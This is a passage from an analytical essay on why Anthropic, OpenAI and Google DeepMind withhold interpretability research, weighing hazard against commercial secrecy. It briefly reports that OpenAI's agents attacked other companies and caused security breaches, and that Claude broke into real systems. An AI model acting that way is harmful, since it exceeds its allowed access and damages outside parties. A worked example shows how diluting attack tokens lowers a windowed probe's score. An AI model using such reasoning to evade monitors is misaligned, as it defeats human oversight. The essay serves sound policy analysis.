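Two other projects rate companies instead of counting papers. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, such as its training data, computing power and the use of its models. For the AI Safety Index, from the campaigning non-profit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades each company on a wider range of safety practices, including published safety research.

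| Rating | Anthropic | Google / Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, October 2023 (out of 100) | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| Transparency Index, May 2024 | 51 | 47 | 49 |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 46 | 41 | 35 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 (out of 4.0) | 2.64 | 1.76 | 2.10 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.31 |

All three companies scored lower on transparency in December 2025 than in May 2024. OpenAI fell 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. This supports the staff accounts less than it appears to, because part of the drop comes from a change in the test. The researchers had rewritten many of the questions in between, and the average for all the companies they rated fell from 58 to 41. OpenAI's larger drop is harder to explain this way, since all three companies faced the same new questions.

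On the AI Safety Index, by contrast, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades rose during 2025, and Anthropic's hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because a company can improve its safety testing while disclosing less about its models. Neither index scores interpretability separately, so a company that published nothing on the subject could still do well on the Transparency Index by describing its training data.

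### Why a steady count can hide heavier withholding

DeepMind's defenders can point to its output. The person close to the company told the Financial Times that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This is perfectly compatible with what the seven scientists said, because the number of published papers depends on how many staff write as well as on how many reviewers approve. An invented lab shows how far the two can diverge:

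| | Before | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers finished | 50 | 80 |
| Papers refused | 5 | 35 |
| Papers published | 45 | 45 |
| Share refused | 10% | 44% |

An outsider would see 45 papers each time and conclude that nothing had changed.

Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If Google DeepMind published the same number of papers each year, its papers per employee would fall by about a fifth annually. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread went from 13 entries in 2024 to 19 in 2025, a 46% increase that is far slower than the company's staff growth. A rising paper count alone therefore can't rule out withholding, though the slower growth isn't evidence of it either, since most of the new employees don't work on interpretability and many never write papers.

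An embargo is even harder to detect. Suppose a lab finishes five papers every month, one of them strategic, and in January starts delaying the strategic ones by six months. In the first year, it publishes 48 ordinary papers and the six strategic ones finished from January to June, for a total of 54 instead of 60. In the second year, the total returns to 60 because six papers held over from the first year replace the six held into the third, but every strategic paper still comes out six months late. The field moves quickly, so by then competitors may be working on other problems and the lab may have replaced the model it studied.

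Paper counts also don't reflect changes inside a paper. Deleting the figure for a model's width, a comparison with a competitor or an unwelcome paragraph doesn't change the total, and neither does replacing a paper on a lab's commercial model with one on an open model.

Testimony can reveal all of these things, because the people involved know what they tried to publish and what reviewers told them, but it can't show how common they are. Researchers whose papers went through without trouble have little reason to write about it, and those whose papers were refused may have to stay quiet to keep their jobs. Each lab already has the numbers outsiders would need: how many papers staff submitted for review, how many were approved unchanged, delayed or refused, and how long the delays lasted. It could publish these figures for interpretability without disclosing any of the research.

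## Hazard or commercial confidentiality: which explains what is withheld?

Because the labs don't say how many papers they refuse or why, outsiders have to work out their motives from what they release and what they leave out. Each motive should lead to a different pattern:

| If a lab worried mainly about | It would first hold back | It could freely release |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tools for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | SAEs for closed models, which outsiders can't run |
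| Faster AI capabilities | General training methods, whichever model they came from | Failed methods, feature labels |
| Attacks on safeguards | Details of the monitors it uses now | Retired monitors, most basic research |
| Competitors | The size, data and computing budget of its closed models, even where these facts are harmless | Work on old models and on other companies' open ones |

More ordinary motives would also affect what a lab withholds. Cost might explain withholding large files and anything that needs months of tidying, but leaving one number out of a paper saves no money. Privacy applies to text from users and copyright to text from books and websites, but neither applies to the number of layers in a model. A lab that cared mostly about its reputation would withhold its failures.

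If a lab would withhold a detail for either safety or commercial reasons, its omission doesn't show which motive was responsible. The most useful details for telling the two apart are harmless ones that are valuable to competitors, such as a model's width, and dangerous ones with little commercial value, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

### Released and withheld items compared

| Item | What the labs release | What they withhold | Explanation that fits best | How firmly |
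|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and similar tools for open models | Weights, code, viewers | Little that outsiders know of | Counts against misuse as the main worry | Firm |
| SAEs and transcoders for closed models | Labels, example texts, selected results | All the weights | Commercial, with low demand as a second reason | Moderate |
| SAE training recipes | Formulas, code, most settings | Settings that hint at a closed model's size | Commercial, for the gaps | Moderate |
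| Layers, width and compute of closed models | Relative depths and cost ratios | Most absolute numbers | Commercial | Firm |
| Feature examples | Selected texts, often from public collections | The closed models' training data | Copyright and privacy for the texts, commercial for the mix of sources | Weak |
| Deployed probes | Designs, error rates, relative costs | Probe weights, thresholds, attack prompts | Hazard for the attack prompts, mixed for the rest | Firm for the prompts, weak for the rest |
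| Negative results | Failed methods, some flaws in products | Unknown | Counts against strict commercial secrecy | Moderate |

### Tools for open models and dictionaries for closed ones

All three labs have released tools for open-weight models, so misuse can't be their main reason for withholding research. A recent project by Anthropic Fellows is a good test case because it has obvious uses for an attacker. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows how to steer open-weight models with single neurons. An active neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap look for a neuron whose vector pushes towards the behaviour they want, then steer with that vector. The method needs no SAE or labelled examples, yet it works about as well as methods that need training.

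They also examined public models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons help show how. Anthropic put the post on its alignment blog even though this finding would be useful to an attacker.

This decision has a good defence. Anyone who has a model's weights can already retrain it to stop refusing requests, so a steering method adds little to what attackers can do, and developers who rely on unlearning need to know that it fails. If this defence is right, misuse is an even weaker reason to withhold an SAE for a closed model, because attackers can't run the model at all.

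Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders also went against the misuse prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), but released training code and finished autoencoders for popular open models. Their withholding of the Claude autoencoders is weak evidence of motive, since releasing one would mean releasing a version of Claude.

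An ordinary SAE for a closed model is a better test of the two explanations. Someone who stole Claude's weights could use an SAE to find the features behind refusals, but they could also retrain the model, so hazard is a weak reason to withhold the SAE. Low demand is a more serious alternative to confidentiality, because hardly anyone could use the file and preparing it for release would waste staff time. But low demand doesn't explain why the labs also withhold their models' widths, which would take no effort to publish and which an SAE would reveal exactly. Commercial confidentiality is therefore the better explanation, although a lab that stopped caring about the width might still not bother to release the SAE.

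### Recipes, layers and computing budgets

The labs publish a great deal about how they train SAEs and withhold only narrow details. Gao and colleagues, for example, left out one setting for GPT-4 that would have roughly revealed the model's width. OpenAI was protecting information about GPT-4, since a lab that wanted to keep competitors from building good SAEs would have withheld the whole training method.

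The missing layer counts, widths and computing budgets are the clearest evidence of a commercial motive, because they would be of little use to a criminal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both named competition as one reason for omitting such details. Carlini's team also left two widths out of its paper at OpenAI's request, although by the time the paper appeared OpenAI had closed the loophole that exposed them.

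A lab could still be withholding harmless facts under a broad rule that it adopted for safety reasons. Telling staff to leave out everything about a model's design is much easier than having a reviewer decide which details are dangerous. But a lab with such a rule could relax it for old models, and Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet still omits the model's size more than two years later.

### Feature examples and negative results

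Copyright and privacy are good reasons not to print a model's training data next to its features. Templeton and colleagues left out the books from one of the public collections they used, which suggests they were concerned about copyright. Neither reason explains why OpenAI didn't disclose the mix of sources behind GPT-4. A statement that a tenth of the training text was computer code, for example, would reveal no private messages or passages from books, but it would help a competitor decide what to collect.

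Concern for reputation explains less of what is withheld than one might expect. Anthropic published Claude's features for scam emails, ghosts and being trapped, all of which a cautious public relations department would have cut. However, outsiders can't know what the team left out.

All three labs have also published negative results that would save competitors money, such as Google DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with a simple probe. These publications are hard to explain if the labs follow strict commercial secrecy, but they fit well with a worry about speeding up AI capabilities, because sharing a method that doesn't work wouldn't speed them up.

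But most of these failures concern research methods. A finding that a product is worse than a competitor's would harm a lab much more, and Google DeepMind scientists have reported that the company held back such comparisons.

### Monitors in use

Labs have a real safety reason to withhold details about a monitor in use, and it can apply even to minor details. Attackers can combine several small hints to find a gap, then use it until the lab notices.

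The clearest case of withholding because of hazard is the set of prompts that Google DeepMind used to turn attacks into stories. Anyone could paste them into a chatbot, and they would do little for a competitor's business, so hazard explains withholding them much better than commercial confidentiality does.

Competition seems a likelier reason than hazard for withholding the number of layers, though the researchers may just have thought it unimportant. Kramár and colleagues did publish the length of the selected probe's windows, ten tokens, which is probably more useful to an attacker. Suppose, for simplicity, that all tokens are weighted equally, and that those from an attack score 10 and the rest score zero. An unbroken attack gives a highest window average of 10, but one attack token in every ten gives only 1. Real prompts are harder to dilute, because a token's activations also reflect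 the text before it, and attackers can't see their scores. Still, a lab willing to publish the window length can't have been very worried about what attackers would learn from the number of layers.

Monitors will become a more important test of why labs withhold details as the labs rely on them more. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent for Anthropic to improve and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which reads a model's activations directly. A monitor that works is both a safeguard and a selling point, so its developer will have good safety and commercial reasons to keep the details private, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which reason explains the decision.

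### Capability risk and its limits as an explanation

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, proposed in 2023 that researchers decide case by case whether to publish interpretability work that could speed up AI development. They suggested first showing risky work only to a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing the rest widely. They expected a few publication decisions to cause most of the benefit or harm, so publishing five minor papers without trouble is little evidence about the risk of publishing a major one.

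They also thought that a sparse coding scheme, such as an SAE, was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that made features readable everywhere in a transformer. A lab that followed their advice might therefore have published its SAE recipes too. The published recipes are good evidence that labs don't keep everything of commercial value secret, but we can't infer much from them about what a lab would do with a riskier discovery.

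The two explanations are hard to separate mainly because a capability hazard and a trade secret are often the same fact. For example, researchers might use features to identify a tenth of the training text that teaches a model nothing, and removing it might make training 20% faster. Publishing the finding would let every lab train faster, so withholding it would both avoid that hazard and give their own lab a lead.

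The lab's next steps would reveal more about its motive. A lab that feared faster progress would avoid using the trick, and might share it with safety researchers elsewhere who agreed not to use it either. Nate Soares, who contributed to the 2023 discussion, wanted a whole research community to work on those terms. A lab that wanted the lead would use the trick immediately and keep it from competitors above all.

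By this test, capability risk alone can't explain why labs keep secret how they train their best models. According to Carlini, Anthropic keeps such work private, and presumably uses it in Claude. Anthropic could reply that it needs strong models to do useful safety research and to influence other companies, and that its lead is therefore a safety measure. It may sincerely believe this, but the same reasoning could justify almost any trade secret.

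Stephen Casper, another contributor, raised two objections to the 2023 argument that also bear on companies' motives for withholding research. He pointed out that techniques for making models easier to interpret usually worsen their performance. OpenAI's sparse models, which need far more computing power than ordinary ones, are a good example. For research like that, capability risk would be a weak reason for secrecy. Casper also thought that people who work on risky research should have no financial stake in it. Reviewers at a company can't easily meet this standard, because their employer benefits when they classify a valuable method as too dangerous to publish.

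Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the other objection in 2023, arguing that if publishing research would do harm, the researchers should probably have worked on something else. If his team follows this principle, it should have few dangerous papers to withhold, and most of what it does withhold must have another explanation. But he was giving his own opinion, not describing Google's rules.

The most serious weakness of this comparison is that the most hazardous work may never appear in any form. Suppose a lab finishes 40 papers. It withholds six because they are dangerous, publishes the other 34, and removes commercial details from 12 of those. Outsiders see 12 omissions, all with commercial explanations, although six of the lab's 18 decisions to withhold something were about hazard. The items in the table are therefore much better evidence of why details are missing from published papers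 than of why a paper never came out.

### What interpretability is worth to a company

The more commercial value interpretability has, the more a lab can gain by hiding its methods from competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it has a lot. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn the research into a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations. He gave the example of mortgage decisions, where the law prevents the use of AI models because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. More generally, he thought that companies would use AI in many more high-stakes jobs if developers could put limits on its possible mistakes.

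The tools weren't ready for this plan. A bank couldn't satisfy a regulator with circuit tracing, which explained about one prompt in four. Amodei himself expected a reliable "MRI for AI" to take five to ten years at the pace of progress at the time, although Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in its models by 2027.

By 2026 at least one competitor would consider paying a great deal for such tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had talked several times with Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in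 other ways.

The $5 billion price is only a rough measure of the research's value, because OpenAI explored paying it but never did. The price might also reflect Goodfire's staff and software, or OpenAI's urgent need for help after the breaches. But nobody considers spending $5 billion on research of only academic interest. Safety and business are hard to separate here because OpenAI needed to know why its agents had attacked other companies both to prevent further harm and to keep selling agents.

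The talks also complicate Goodfire's position as an assessor. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a recent attempt to buy an assessor is an obvious conflict to disclose. Anthropic also has an interest, since it is one of Goodfire's investors. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

It is less clear whether this value influences the labs' own research teams. Two commenters in the 2023 discussion gave different views, neither with inside evidence. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under considerable pressure to help the company build more capable models. The other thought the team probably had almost complete freedom to choose its research.

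### Why labs publish methods anyway

A lab can publish a method and keep most of the method's commercial value. Only Anthropic can compute Claude's activations, so only Anthropic can sell explanations of Claude's behavior, however many people know how to train an SAE. A competitor that copies the method can explain only its own models. The lab therefore loses little by publishing the method, but it gets no comparable benefit from publishing a closed model's details.

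Publishing also helps with recruitment. Amodei's essay announcing the plan for a commercial advantage also advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and encouraged neuroscientists to enter the field. Researchers usually want their work to be known, and candidates can judge a team much better by its papers than by its job advertisements.

Methods are also hard to keep secret when staff move between companies. OpenAI was considering paying billions for Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata there. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, where he was a lead author on the 2023 paper on explaining neurons.

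Researchers also move between the three labs. Dan Mossing co-wrote a post on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025, and by May 2026 he was an author of the Anthropic paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Subhash Kantamneni, another author of that paper, had earlier worked with Josh Engels, who is now at Google DeepMind, on a study questioning the usefulness of SAEs.

Researchers who leave a lab take their ideas with them, so a lab that hides a method may gain only a short lead. But they can't memorise a sparse autoencoder with hundreds of billions of weights. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have good reason to publish its methods and keep files such as these weights private, which is close to what the labs do.

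Outsiders also improve what the labs publish. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens, which borrowed from the R-lens posted on LessWrong, revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than both earlier lenses. Within three months, Anthropic had a better tool that it can use on Claude.

Finally, publishing can improve a lab's standing with governments and the public. Amodei wanted governments to require AI companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. A company with a strong interpretability team would look good under such a rule. Lindsey sees a growing need to explain clearly to the public why models misbehave. After Claude broke into real systems, explaining why was important both for safety and for reassuring Anthropic's customers.

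Safety may still be a real concern. Amodei argued that interpretability was in a race with AI progress, and he urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into it. He told competitors that if they didn't want Anthropic to have the advantage, they should invest more. A company that wanted only to keep its lead would have had no reason to encourage its competitors to invest.

### Judgements for each lab

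The evidence differs enough between the labs that a single verdict would be misleading.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders for closed models | Mainly commercial, moderate | Mainly commercial, moderate | Unclear whether any exist |
| Size and computing budget of closed models | Mainly commercial, fairly firm | Commercial, firm | Probably commercial, moderate |
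| General interpretability methods | Mostly published; hazard could explain any gaps, weak | Mostly published; no clear reason for the gaps | Mostly published; commercial delay possible, weak |
| Training data behind feature examples | Copyright, weak | Copyright, privacy or commercial, undecided | Probably commercial for Gemma's data mix, weak |
| Details of deployed monitors | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Hazard for the attack prompts, firm; mixed for the rest |
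| Unflattering results | No clear sign of suppression | No clear sign of suppression | Commercial or reputational for comparisons with competitors, moderate |

Section 6 suggested that Anthropic considers hazard when deciding whether to publish a paper, and competition when deciding which details to include. That is still the best reading, but it relies on Anthropic's own description of its hazard review, and nobody outside the company can name a paper that the review stopped. Shone and Dunlap's post shows that the company will publish methods with some potential for misuse, at least for open models.

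The commercial explanation is strongest for OpenAI, mainly because the two widths it asked Carlini's team to withhold seem useful mostly to competitors. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI has withheld interpretability work because it was hazardous. Hazard seems a poor reason to withhold even the toxic persona direction in GPT-4o, since outsiders would need the model's weights to add the direction and make the model malicious.

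Google DeepMind is the hardest to judge. The reports that it delays strategic papers by six months are the most direct evidence of a commercial rule at any of the three labs, but those reports don't mention interpretability. Its interpretability team has published more about its failed methods than a strictly commercial policy would allow, and the lab has the clearest example of withholding something dangerous. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turns to practical problems, which may make the lab's behaviour easier to interpret. An improved SAE for Gemma has little commercial value, but a cheaper way to catch misuse of Gemini could save Google money every day. If Google DeepMind starts publishing papers on such practical methods six months late while still publishing its Gemma work promptly, competition will be the most likely reason.
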